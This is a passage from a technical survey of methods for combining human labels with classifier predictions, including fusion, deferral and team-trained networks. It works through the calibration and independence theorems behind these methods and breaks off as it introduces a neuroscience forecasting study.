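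The shortlist method, which the paper proposes, uses the network's probabilities to produce a list of classes that is almost certain to include the true one. With DenseNet, the lists averaged 3.75 of the ten classes. Each selected person must choose from the list, and a majority vote decides the final answer. However, the study simulated these choices from confusion matrices, which don't account for several people being misled by the same picture, so the vote looks more accurate than it might be with real people.

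### Paying for fewer labels

The subset algorithm requires everyone's label before it can select which ones to use, so it doesn't reduce the cost of labeling. PLACO, the method of Mallela and colleagues, selects people first and then collects their labels.

It begins by predicting what each person would say. The probability of a given answer is the person's chance of giving it for each class, weighted by the model's probability for that class:

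P(person *i* says *l* | *m*) = Σⱼ φᵢ(*l* | *j*) × *p*(*j*)

The person in the first animal table often calls cats dogs. If a model gives bear 0.50, cat 0.45 and dog 0.05, the chance that this person says "bear" is 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.04, or about 0.44. The chances for "cat" and "dog" are 0.37 and 0.20, so PLACO predicts that the person will say "bear". This prediction can help decide whom to ask, but it can't replace the person's answer because it comes entirely from the model's output and the matrix and adds no information about the photograph.

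PLACO then gives each person a value for the picture. With *h* for the predicted label, *j* for the class that PLACO provisionally treats as true, and *a* for the person's accuracy on their worst class, it computes

*s* = φ(*h* | *j*) + 2*a* − 1

and sets the value to *s* / (1 − *s*). The provisional class is the one for which the product of everybody's values is largest. PLACO asks everyone whose value exceeds 1, or the highest-valued person if nobody's does, and fuses their real labels with the model's probabilities using the formula for several people.

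Mallela and colleagues derive *s* as a lower limit on the matrix entry for the person's real answer, assuming that answer is correct. The derivation works only if the predicted label is wrong. For a person who is 90% accurate on every class, a correct prediction gives a "lower limit" of 1.7, which is impossible for a probability. PLACO sets the value to a billion in such cases. People who are equally accurate on every class reach that cap once their accuracy is two-thirds, so the rule gives a 70% labeller and a 99% one the same value when it predicts that both will name the provisional class. The rule is better understood as a rough way to find reliable people than as a way to maximise a guaranteed accuracy.

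The tests used groups of 5, 7, 10 and 15 simulated people with accuracies from 30% to 90%. PLACO predicted only 25% to 35% of their labels correctly, though this was better than three simpler ways of guessing. Even so, its final predictions were about as accurate as those of Singh and colleagues' algorithm, which had access to everyone's labels, and it cost much less. The paper shows the accuracies and costs only as graphs. A second version of PLACO works within a fixed budget, set in the tests at about a tenth of the average cost of asking everyone. It was less accurate than the first version, but the gap was smaller for larger groups, which also had larger budgets.

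It is hard to tell how much the case-by-case predictions contributed, because the main comparison doesn't include a method that always asks the few most accurate people. Such a method might do well when two-thirds or more of the predicted labels are wrong. Each person's cost was also random and unrelated to their accuracy, so good labellers were often cheap, whereas real specialists usually charge more.

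With PLACO, not everyone has to label every case, but the method still assumes conditional independence and needs a confusion matrix for each person, estimated in advance from labelled examples. The independence assumption nearly holds in the simulation because a simulated person with 70% accuracy has the same 70% chance of being right on every picture, however blurred it is.

### Predicting what a panel would say

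Showalter, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction*, define the correct answer as the label that gets the most votes from a panel of people, with ties broken at random. Their method predicts this label while asking as few panel members as possible.

The method treats the model's output as a set of imaginary votes. For each class *k* the starting count is

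α*ₖ* = *w* × *qₖ* + *c*

where *qₖ* is the model's recalibrated probability, *w* is the number of human votes that the model's opinion is worth, and *c* is a small count that every class receives. These counts define a Dirichlet distribution, the kind that Kerrigan and colleagues used as a prior for the confusion matrix. Here it describes how opinion about one particular picture is divided among people. Each real vote adds 1 to the count for its class. After every vote the method computes the probability that the leading class will win the full panel's vote, and it stops asking when this probability passes a chosen threshold.

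Suppose the panel has three members, the threshold is 90%, *w* is 4 and *c* is zero. The model gives bear 0.75, dog 0.20 and cat 0.05.

| Votes so far | Counts for bear, dog, cat | Most likely panel answer | Probability | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0.8, 0.2 | Bear | 0.81 | Ask someone |
| "Bear" | 4, 0.8, 0.2 | Bear | 0.94 | Stop |
| "Dog" | 3, 1.8, 0.2 | Dog | 0.57 | Ask again |
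| "Dog", "bear" | 4, 1.8, 0.2 | Bear | 0.68 | Ask the third person |

In the third row, dog is more likely to win although bear has the higher count. The panel has only three votes and dog already has one, while the model's imaginary votes don't count towards the result.

The method learns *w*, *c* and the recalibration as it goes, using only the votes it has already collected. It doesn't need a labelled training set or advance knowledge of the model's accuracy. The recalibration resembles temperature scaling but has a separate setting for each class, so it can correct errors that differ between classes.

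Showalter and colleagues tested how well the method performs after a sudden change in the data. They ran it on the 1,200 clearest pictures in ImageNet-16H and then on the 1,200 noisiest, using networks that had never trained on noisy pictures. The panel had six people. The table compares the version that simplifies the calculation by treating the panel as very large with the strongest of three simpler methods. The figures are error rates against the panel's vote, averaged over five networks.

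| Average votes bought per picture | Simpler method, clear pictures | New method, clear pictures | Simpler method, noisy pictures | New method, noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 11.6% | 31.7% | 19.7% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 5.5% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 7.7% |

On the noisy pictures, the new method did better with an average of one vote than the simpler one did with two. With two votes instead of six, it predicted the panel's answer on all but 1.5% of the clear pictures. However, the averages cover the whole sequence, and the new method requested fewer votes than the other methods on the clear pictures and more on the noisy ones. Part of its advantage on the noisy pictures therefore comes from using more votes where the network had become unreliable. A hospital would want this if its scanner began producing worse images.

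In another experiment, people were available only for the first 1,000 pictures. The recalibration learned by then raised a network's accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points. The gain was largest for the weakest network and under half a point for the strongest, so the method can't replace the people for long.

All these errors are disagreements with the panel, which may itself be wrong. A single person in this dataset mislabels about 40% of the noisiest pictures, so an error rate of 8.3% against the vote of six such people is weak evidence of how often the method identified the object in the photograph. When most of the panel makes the same mistake and the network is right, the method also learns to give the network less weight in such cases.

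The choice of target also changes the independence assumption. The fusion formula assumes that errors are independent across all pictures of the same class. Showalter and colleagues assume only that votes are independent given how opinion is divided on each picture. A blur that makes most people say "dog" is part of that division, so it doesn't cause double counting. The method can treat the blur this way because it predicts opinion, and a shared mistake is evidence of what the next person will say. It doesn't record who cast each vote, however, so an expert's vote counts as much as a beginner's.

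### Training the model for the team

All these methods use a network trained to be as accurate as possible on its own. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) instead trained a network to reduce the errors of the whole team.

Suppose a network can learn either to tell trucks from ships or to tell similar dog breeds apart, but not both, and either would let it classify 5 more pictures in 100 correctly. People hardly ever confuse trucks with ships, so a team that includes a person gains more if the network learns the breeds. Training the network to minimize the team's loss, which is the penalty for final errors plus the cost of asking people, favors learning the distinctions that people need help with.

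The system of Wilder and colleagues predicts the answer from the image, decides whether a human label is worth its price, and combines any label it requests with its own prediction. Engineers usually train the predictor first and then build the other parts around it. Wilder and colleagues trained all the parts together, so the decision about when to request a label also influenced what the predictor learned. They tested the system on classifying galaxies in telescope images from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers label galaxies, and on detecting the spread of breast cancer in lymph-node slides that pathologists had also judged. In both tasks, the human-AI teams outperformed people alone and the predictor alone, and joint training worked better than the two-stage procedure.

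With this approach, the network doesn't have to stay fixed, and people don't have to label every case. It also learns from data how to combine the two answers, so it doesn't have to assume conditional independence. However, it needs human labels during training, and it assumes that its users will make the same kinds of mistakes as the people who supplied those labels. A network that became less accurate on trucks and ships during training would work poorly with someone who confuses them, or when nobody is available.

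*Forming Effective Human-AI Teams* (2022) applies the idea to several experts by training a classifier together with a system that assigns each case to the most suitable team member. This is deferral, because only one team member decides each case. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that can either defer or combine predictions. With three experts, it has seven options for each case: use the AI alone, hand the case to one of the experts, or combine the AI's prediction with one expert's label.

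Such systems are difficult to train because a small change in the price of human labels can make them send every case to people or none. Zhang and colleagues instead set a target for the share of cases that the AI handles alone. The penalty for falling short is the square of the shortfall, multiplied by a weight that grows during training.

They scored each method by its average accuracy over the full range of such shares. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, their system scored 88.9% and the best earlier method 81.2%. The experts in that test were artificial. Each was perfect on about a third of the subject areas and wrong half the time on the rest, so choosing the right expert mattered more than usual. With real annotators' labels on medical images, their system beat the best earlier method by between 1.0 and 2.8 percentage points.

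### Learning from noisy labels and working with new people

Most of the methods so far need ground truth for training, or at least a record of each person's past labels. Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for ground truth by estimating a consensus label from the annotators' answers and a classifier's predictions, and discarding pictures on which the consensus is too uncertain. An earlier method, LECOMH ("learning to complement with multiple humans"), also starts from an estimated consensus. It then trains a module that decides how to use the people, with a cost for each label. But it works only with the people whose labels it was trained on, so it would not work with a newly hired radiologist.

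*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) is a method for people who were not in the training data. It sorts annotators into a few profiles, such as people who tend to confuse horses with deer, and trains a separate network for each profile.

1. For every annotator with at least 20 labels per class, the method collects 20 of them from each class. It groups annotators whose collections are similar.
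2. It estimates one confusion matrix per group and uses it to generate extra labels with the group's typical mistakes.
3. It trains a network for each group that takes both the picture and a person's label and produces the final answer.
4. A new person labels a small set of pictures whose true classes are known. The method assigns them to the closest group and uses that group's network from then on.

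This is a compromise between one matrix for a whole crowd, which hides individual habits, and one matrix per person, which takes many labels to estimate. The network in step 3 also takes both the picture and the label as input, so it can learn to give a person's label less weight when the picture is blurred, which a confusion matrix can't do.

The clearest test used annotators from one set of CIFAR-10 labels for training and 2,571 people from CIFAR-10H as newcomers. The method rejected anyone who was more accurate than the network on the small set of pictures, leaving 2,022. Their accuracy averaged 94.0%, the network alone reached about 97.1%, and the combination reached 99.3%. All 2,022 did better with the method than without it. The rejection step matters for that result because the combination can be less accurate than a very accurate person alone. In another test, one pathologist's accuracy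 fell from 99.6% to 99.3% with the method.

Pitawela and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the profiles. Without them, average accuracy on CIFAR-10H was 91.1%, lower than the people's own accuracy. This figure is hard to accept, because the paper also reports that 1,949 of the 2,022 people still improved. The other 73 would each have had to lose about 80 percentage points to lower the average that much. The two CIFAR-10H profiles were also barely distinct, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means clearly separate ones. Results for two other datasets are uncertain because the paper gives two quite different accuracies for the same people. On Fashion-MNIST-H, a set of labelled clothing pictures, these are 66% and about 89%.

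The newcomers' labels in the final test were also simulated. The study estimated a confusion matrix from each person's real labels and drew new labels from it. These labels reflect how often the person confuses one class with another, but they don't depend on the individual picture, so a blurred photo of a cat is no harder for the simulated person than a sharp one. Conditional independence therefore holds by construction, so the test can't show how the method handles mistakes that people and networks share.

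L2CU needs neither ground truth for the main training data nor a long record of each user. It still assumes that newcomers resemble earlier annotators and that their habits don't change. Each newcomer also has to label a set of pictures with known answers, which grows with the number of classes. At 20 pictures per class, that means 200 pictures for ten classes and 2,000 for a hundred.

### Separate models for agreeing and for correcting

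Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, also train models for a team, but in their setting the person sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision, so a recommendation helps only if the person is willing to follow it.

They describe this willingness with a simple model. People keep their own answer when their confidence in it is above a threshold. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases in which the AI agrees with them. If the AI disagrees with a person on 30% of the cases they feel sure about, the person will follow its advice on 70% of the others.

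This creates a conflict for a network trained to complement people. Correcting someone who is confident and wrong has no direct benefit, because in this model they keep their answer anyway, and it makes them less likely to take advice when they are unsure. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove, for a simplified class of models, that a single network can't in general be optimal at both agreeing and correcting. They therefore train one network to reproduce people's answers where people are confident, and another to predict the true answers where they are not. For each case, the person sees the recommendation of whichever network is more confident.

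The test used ten ImageNet classes: five everyday objects that people recognise easily and five dog breeds that they often confuse. People alone were 65.1% accurate.

| AI that gives the advice | AI alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| One network trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One network trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two networks, with the more confident one giving advice | 82.6% | 75.1% |

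The team was most accurate with advice from the two networks, 6 percentage points ahead of its accuracy with advice from the ordinary network. But the two networks alone would have been right 82.6% of the time, so adding a person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and there was no complementarity. The comparison also favours the pair, because the researchers stopped training each network early, at roughly human accuracy, to leave people something to contribute, and two partly trained networks with different specialities can together have learned more than one.

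The study simulated all the human decisions, using confusion matrices to generate people's answers and the same behavioural model that had guided the design of the networks to generate their reactions to advice. The result therefore shows that the two networks work if people behave as the model assumes. The study did not test whether people do behave that way, or what happens when someone learns that one of the networks was trained to agree with them even when they are wrong.

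Fusion doesn't need such a network, because a fixed rule sets how much the AI's answer counts, whether or not the person trusts it. If the estimates are accurate, a rule that combined the simulated people's labels with the two networks' predictions should do at least as well as the 82.6% the networks reach on their own, but the drawback of fusion is that the person no longer has the final say.

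## Mathematical results on when fusion fails

The fusion formula treats the person's answer and the model's as separate evidence. This assumption was accurate enough in the image tests for fusion to help. Several mathematical results show what happens when the person and the model share evidence, when nobody has measured how their predictions relate, or when the mix of cases changes.

### Counting shared evidence twice

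Suppose a photograph is so blurred that nobody could be certain what it shows. A model gives bear a probability of 0.7 and dog 0.3. These are the true probabilities, meaning that 70 of every 100 photographs that look like this show bears. A person looks at the same photograph and has no other information about it. Over all the photographs this person has labelled, they were right about 80% of the bears and 80% of the dogs.

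| Person's answer | Product for bear | Product for dog | Fused probability of bear | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bear" | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| "Dog" | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The model's 0.7 was the correct probability in both cases, because the person's answer was based only on an image that the model had already used in full. If the two agree, double counting only makes the result overconfident, but if they disagree, it changes the decision to "dog", which is wrong 70% of the time.

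The trouble is that the 80% is an average over easy and hard pictures. For example, a collection might have 210 photographs, half of them of bears. On the 110 sharp ones, both the person and the model are always right. On the 100 blurred ones, the model gives "bear" a probability of 0.7 for half and 0.3 for the other half. The person has the same impression and says "bear" for 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, regardless of which animal is in the picture. On average, the person gets 58 of the blurred photographs right and 168 of all 210, which is 80%.

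Among the blurred photographs with a bear probability of 0.7, the person says "bear" for 70% of the bears and 70% of the dogs, so the answer carries no information. A confusion matrix made from these photographs alone would leave the probability at 0.7. The matrix for the whole collection changes it, and the fused answer follows the person on every blurred photograph. The model alone gets 180 of the 210 right (86%), and fusion gets 168 (80%).

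More data would not help. Kerrigan and colleagues proved a bound on estimation error, but it assumes conditional independence, and extra labels would only make the estimate of the 80% more precise. Recalibrating the fused probabilities wouldn't correct the decisions either, because temperature scaling can lower the 0.90 but can't raise the 0.37 above one half.

How much harm this does depends on how uncertain the cases are. If the model correctly gives bear 0.99, the same person moves it to 0.998 or 0.96, and the decision stays the same. In a yes/no task, someone who is 80% accurate on both answers can overturn the model only when its top probability is below 0.80. Double counting is therefore most dangerous where even a perfect model would often be unsure, as in predicting whether a patient will recover. (People who weigh an AI's advice in their heads can make the same mistake.)

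### What fusion preserves and what it loses

Nalisnick and colleagues prove theorems about this problem. They model a party's knowledge as a way of sorting cases into groups, and a calibrated party gives each case the class frequencies of its group. Its predictions range from the overall class frequencies, if it puts every case in one group, to the true probabilities, if it gives every distinct case its own group. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated on their own groups, and that the person's label is a random draw from the person's internal probabilities, as with the person above who said "bear" 70% of the time.

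The first result is that the fusion formula preserves the model's calibration if the human label and the model's probabilities are conditionally independent given the true class. Among all cases with the same model probabilities and the same human label, the fused probabilities then match how often each class occurs.

Fusion does not preserve the person's calibration. Suppose a model assigns a 0.75 probability of a bear to every photograph in a set. The person can see more and sorts the set into two equal halves, one with 90% bears and one with 60%. They say "bear" for 90% of the first half and 60% of the second. The fused probability of a bear is then 0.78 after "bear" and 0.66 after "dog". Both figures are correct on average but wrong within each half, where the person's own probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6. The person's label doesn't identify which half a photograph came from, and the confusion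 matrix averages the two halves together.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss occurs even with the best possible rule for combining one label with the model's probabilities, provided that three conditions hold: the person sometimes gives the same label in two of their groups, the model doesn't separate those groups, and the true frequencies in them differ. In a simulation with four groups each for the person and the model, the best rule had no calibration error across the model's groups, but its error across the person's groups was 0.09 when the person's and model's information overlapped and 0.14 when it was independent.

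The theorem allows two exceptions. The person's groups may be so coarse that each always produces its own label, or the model may already be calibrated within every group. In the second case, the person's label adds nothing because the model's predictions already reflect everything the person knows. A confidence rating like the one the Bayesian joint model uses should recover part of the loss, since the person in the example could report being surer about the first half.

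Losing the person's calibration wastes information but does not necessarily make the fused prediction worse than the model's own. Fusion does make the prediction worse when the model knows the true probabilities and the person works from the same features. In that case, the formula gives the wrong probabilities for any person whose labels are informative at all.

In the proof, the model has already used everything in the photograph, so the person's label should not change its prediction. The formula leaves the prediction unchanged only if the person is equally likely to give that label whatever the true class. If this were true of every label, the person would be answering without regard to the picture.

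The formula's main assumption therefore holds less well as the model improves. As the model's groups become finer, they capture more of the information the person noticed, so the formula counts more of that information twice. Nalisnick and colleagues call this over-sharpening, because agreement between the person and the model pushes the probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A rule that learns from the person's and the model's answers on the same cases can avoid this, because it can learn to ignore a person who adds nothing.

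### The best temperature for fusion

If shared evidence distorts the formula, the temperature that best calibrates the model alone may not be the best for fusion. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on the least noisy pictures in ImageNet-16H. They softened or sharpened VGG-19's probabilities with a range of temperatures and fused each version with one randomly chosen human label per picture. They repeated this five times with new labels and new splits of the data.

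The best-calibrated version of the network did not give the best fused predictions on any of three measures. Fused accuracy was highest when the network's calibration error was 0.22, fused calibration was best when that error was 0.10, and fused log-likelihood, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, was best when it was 0.12. On each measure, at least three better-calibrated versions of the network gave worse results. A similar test on CIFAR-10H, with human labels made artificially less certain, showed the same trend.

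This seems to contradict the 2021 finding by Kerrigan and colleagues that calibration helps. Temperature scaling gave a lower fused error rate than raw probabilities in eleven of twelve combinations of network and image set. With GoogLeNet on the least noisy images, for example, the error rate fell from 8.06% to 6.80%.

Whether the two results conflict depends on the direction of the miscalibration. Calibration error has no sign, but the network's accuracy can help show whether an error of 0.22 came from too much confidence or too little. Confidence can't go above 100%, so a network that is overconfident throughout has a calibration error no larger than its error rate. VGG-19 mislabelled 11.1% of these pictures in the 2021 tests. If the network in the newer test was about as accurate, a calibration error of 0.22 means it was underconfident, at a temperature above the calibrated one. The calibration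 errors at the other two optima are too close to 0.11 to show whether the network was overconfident or underconfident there.

Raw deep networks are usually overconfident, so both papers favour raising the temperature from its raw value, but they differ on how far. The 2021 paper also tried a range of temperatures on this network, and its fitted one did better than both the underconfident and the overconfident settings. The newer test is small enough for chance to matter. With one label per picture and 30% of 1,200 pictures held out, each run scored about 360 pictures, so each picture changes accuracy by 0.28 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that the best temperature for fusion can differ from the calibrated one than there is for the exact size of the difference.

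An underconfident optimum also does not fit the simplest account of double counting. In the 210 photographs above, the person's label was the redundant one. The best decisions there come from sharpening the model's 0.70 to more than 0.80, with a temperature below about 0.61, so that the person can never overrule it. The best log-likelihood comes from softening 0.70 to 0.63, with a temperature of about 1.6, which partly offsets the excess confidence when the two agree. On ImageNet-16H, however, the best setting for accuracy gave the network less weight and the person more. The people there evidently had information about the pictures that VGG-19's predictions lacked, whereas the theorem assumes a perfect model.

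In practice, choosing the temperature by scoring the fused predictions is safer than choosing it by scoring the model alone, but it requires cases that both the human and the model have labelled, which the original method did not need.

### A person with separate information

In theory, these complications disappear when the person and the model have separate information. To test this, Nalisnick and colleagues used HAM10000, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions that also records each patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body. The model was ResNet-18, a small image network. Other statistical models simulated the human, so the researchers could control what information the simulated human received.

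The first simulated human used the same image network as the model, so it duplicated the model's evidence completely. The second was a weaker network trained on smaller images. The third had both the image and the patient's record, and the fourth had only the record. Each gave a single label, drawn at random according to its predicted probabilities.

For the human with only the record, the best-calibrated model gave the best fused accuracy, calibration and log-likelihood. For the human with picture and record, the third-best-calibrated model was best on all three. For the duplicate, fused accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated model, and the fused probabilities were best with the fifth-best-calibrated model. An extreme setting makes sense for the duplicate's accuracy because its label is a noisier copy of the model's answer, and the best decisions come from overruling that label.

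Real people are not calibrated, so the researchers also corrupted the simulated labels in seven ways. They replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels with wrong ones, or replaced 20% or 40% with either the most common diagnosis or the rarest. They tested each corruption on four simulated humans with two measures, and the predicted pattern held in 55 of the 56 results. The best-calibrated model was always best for the human with only the record. For the other three, it was best only once, with the weaker image network under 30% noise.

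That one exception suggests another reading of the main result. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the weaker network's labels carried little usable information once 30% of them were wrong. When labels carry no information, the fused prediction is the model's own, so the best-calibrated model gives the best-calibrated result. The human with only the record may be in a similar position, since age, sex and body site are weak evidence for a diagnosis. An expert with separate, strong information, such as a doctor who knew the patient's history well, would test the theory better.

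### Deferral and hidden information

Deferral avoids the problem of combining evidence, because either the person or the model decides each case alone and keeps whatever calibration it had. The difficulty is then in choosing who decides, which is the router's job. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router makes the fewest possible errors exactly when its groups separate the cases where the person is more likely to be right from the cases where the model is.

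The more specific the person's expertise, the narrower those groups have to be. At the extreme, the router requires so much information about when the person is right that it could almost make the predictions itself. The theorem also provides a practical reason to give the router the model's probabilities as an input. One of the earliest deferral systems did this, but most later ones estimate the person's chance of being right from the case alone.

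Deferral is also harder when the person knows something that the system can't observe. Consider scans on which a model gives a tumour a probability of 0.75. A doctor who knows the patient's history is right 95% of the time on the half of these scans where the history is helpful, and 45% of the time on the half where it is misleading. The router receives only the scan, so it can use only the doctor's average accuracy, 70%. This is below 75%, so it never sends these scans to the doctor, and the system's accuracy is 75%. A router that also received the history would send the doctor only the scans where the history is helpful, and the system would reach 85%.

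The problem is inherent in deferral, because hidden information is also the reason to defer to a person. Without it, nobody could outperform a model that made the best possible use of the scan.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that fusion suits this situation better because the doctor's label adds some of the hidden information to the result. In the example, if the doctor's accuracy is the same on both answers and the history is independent of the scan given the diagnosis, the fused probability of a tumour is 0.875 when the doctor reports one and 0.56 when the doctor doesn't. These probabilities are more informative than a constant 0.75, but both are above one half, so the decision is always "tumour" and accuracy is still 75%. To reach 85%, the doctor would also have to report whether the history was decisive, because a fusion rule can't determine that from the label alone either.

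### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that having a person give calibrated probabilities instead of a bare label is not enough to solve these problems.

The theorem concerns yes/no decisions by two or more parties, each of which gives a calibrated probability. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or following whoever is most confident. A strategy is reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than complementarity. The theorem is that every reliable strategy follows the same party every time, except in cases where another party is completely certain.

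The proof builds a set of cases on which a given strategy fails. Here is one for averaging, with 24 patients.

| Patients | Ill? | Person's probability | Model's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 2 | No | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 7 | No | 0 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 7 | No | 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Of the five patients to whom the person gives a 0.6 probability of illness, three are ill, and of the ten given 0.3, three are ill. The same is true of the model. Each party alone classifies 19 patients correctly. The average probability is below one half for every patient, so averaging classifies them all as healthy and gets 18 right, fewer than either party alone. Following the more confident party also gets 18 right.

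The first three rows start from a pair of probabilities, 0.6 and 0.3, at which averaging overrules the person. The construction makes the truth for that pair the opposite of averaging's answer, then adds other patients so that both the person and the model stay calibrated. In this block, averaging gets 9 of 12 right, the person 10 and the model 9. The last three rows do the same with a pair at which averaging overrules the model. When the two blocks are combined, averaging is less accurate than both the person and the model. Peng and colleagues show that such blocks exist for any strategy that sometimes overrules each party, with any number of parties. Only strategies that never overrule one particular party avoid this failure.

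Multiplying the parties' odds, as fusion does under conditional independence, does no better. Suppose the example is extended with 24 more patients, with every answer and probability reversed, so that exactly half of the 48 are ill. Multiplying the odds then gives the right answer for 36 patients, whereas each party alone is right for 38. The parties' predictions in this example are far from conditionally independent, and this can't be detected from either party's calibration.

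Calibration is too weak because it describes each party's predictions separately. In the table, every patient to whom the person gives 0.6 and the model 0.3 is ill. In another population, every patient with that pair of probabilities could be healthy. For example, a group of 41 patients could consist of 14 healthy ones with that pair, 21 ill ones to whom the person gives 0.6 and the model 1, and 6 ill ones to whom the person gives 1 and the model 0.3. Both parties are calibrated here too. A rule based only on the two probabilities cannot distinguish this population from the one in the table.

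Fitting a rule to records of both parties' predictions for the same cases, like those in the first table, would soon reveal that 0.6 together with 0.3 means "ill". The rule would then classify all 24 patients correctly, using information found only in the combination of the two predictions. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions rely either on such joint data or on independence. They recommend learning from joint data because nobody can guarantee independence between a person and an AI model.

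The fusion formula described earlier relies on independence. Logistic regression and the Bayesian joint model instead learn from cases that both the human and the AI have answered, so the theorem does not rule out a gain from those methods.

The exception for certainty permits a simple arrangement in which one party makes every decision and the other may overrule it only when completely certain. A prediction with a calibrated probability of exactly 1 is correct whatever anyone else predicts, but one with a calibrated probability of 0.95 may be right far less than 95% of the time when the other party disagrees. The arrangement has limited practical use because few people or networks are always right when their stated confidence is 100%, but it could help catch obvious mistakes.

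The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how common such cases are. It also applies only to yes/no decisions scored by accuracy, and Peng and colleagues leave tasks with more than two classes as an open question. With squared error, which measures how far a probability is from the truth, plain averaging is reliable because the error of an average is never more than the average of the errors, so it can't exceed the worse party's error. Other researchers look for weaker guarantees that hold when the AI's quality is unknown.

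### A claimed limit that does not hold up

Guo and colleagues claim to have found tight bounds on what any rule based on answers and confidence can achieve. Their threshold for the correlation between errors conflicts with their own proof, and their other formulas have problems that are just as serious. They give the accuracy of the best possible team as

*A*(team) = *a* + *e* × Φ((*d* − κ) / √2)

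where *a* is the better party's accuracy, *e* is its error rate, and Φ is again the area under the standard normal curve. The quantity *d* measures how well the less sensitive party's evidence separates the two answers, and κ is a penalty for correlated errors, which is zero when the errors are uncorrelated.

Two people who guess by tossing separate coins provide a simple test of the formula. Each is right half the time, their evidence does not distinguish between the possible answers, and their errors are uncorrelated. The formula gives a combined accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × Φ(0) = 0.75, but no rule can be right 75% of the time by combining two coin tosses unrelated to the question. This case is well within the paper's stated conditions, which are meant for parties close to chance.

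When both parties are 80% accurate, the printed equation for the threshold gives a correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The text gives 0.8. The paper notes that this equation is exact only near chance. Its lower bound on the gain from combining can also give impossible values, and the paper gives no such caveat for it. For example, if a model is 90% accurate, a person is 61% accurate and their errors are uncorrelated, their sensitivities differ by 2 under the paper's signal-detection assumptions. The bound then gives a gain of at least 25 percentage points, which would make the team at least 115% accurate.

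Guo and colleagues report that their predictions correlate at 0.94 with observed team accuracy on ImageNet-16H. Despite this good fit, the formulas produce impossible values, so the bounds shouldn't be used to support any conclusion, including the paper's explanation of why most human–AI teams fail to beat their better member.

### When the base rate changes

A rule that was correct when researchers fitted it can fail on a new population. The easiest change to work through is a change in the base rate, the share of cases in each class.

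Suppose that half the scans used to calibrate a model showed a disease. On a new scan the model gives the disease a probability of 0.8. A radiologist also reports the disease. Radiologists like this one report it in 80% of the patients who have it and in 20% of those who don't. Fusion gives

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

A hospital then uses the same system for screening, where only 5% of patients have the disease. The model and the radiologist behave as before, so the formula still returns 0.94 for such a scan, but the true probability of disease is about 0.46.

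To see why, suppose the model gives the value 0.8 to 40% of the patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. If the two groups are the same size, this value is calibrated, because 80% of the patients who receive it have the disease.

| | Half have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease, of 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| … model gives 0.8 | 2,000 | 200 |
| … and radiologist reports it | 1,600 | 160 |
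| Patients without the disease | 5,000 | 9,500 |
| … model gives 0.8 | 500 | 950 |
| … and radiologist reports it | 100 | 190 |
| Share with the disease among those reported | 94% | 46% |

Correcting the model's probabilities before fusion solves this problem. The correction multiplies the probability of each class by the class's new base rate, divides it by the old one, and rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, this gives 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.08 for the disease and 0.2 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.38 for its absence. After rescaling, the model's probability of disease is about 0.17 instead of 0.8, and fusing that with the radiologist's report gives 0.46.

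Temperature scaling can't make this correction. In a yes/no task it moves probabilities towards or away from one half but never across it, so no temperature turns 0.8 into 0.17. Even with a temperature refitted on screening data, the model's probability of disease for this scan would stay above one half.

The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. If the disease also looks different in screening, perhaps because it is at an earlier stage, the model's probabilities need new calibration data. The radiologist's confusion matrix may also change. Each row describes patients with the same true class, so the base rate does not enter the matrix directly, but a radiologist who seldom sees the disease might become less likely to report it. Both the 80% and the 20% would then fall, and the hospital would have to measure them again.

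## Recorded predictions in forecasting, text evaluation and medicine

In the image tests, the mixed pair did best when the person and the network were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. Researchers have since collected similar records for language models. People and models answer the same questions separately, and a fixed rule then combines their answers. The combination outperforms either alone on some of these tasks, but on others adding the person's answers barely improves the model's predictions or makes them worse.

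### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

Yáñez and colleagues used BrainBench, a test in which each question shows two versions of the abstract of a published neuroscience paper, and the task is to pick the real one. In the other version, GPT-4 has changed the results, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The 171 neuroscientists in the study each judged three of 100 such pairs and rated their confidence on a slider, giving 503 usable answers. The models were three sizes of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, and the gap between the two perplexities served as its confidence.

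The combination rule is the logistic regression described earlier:

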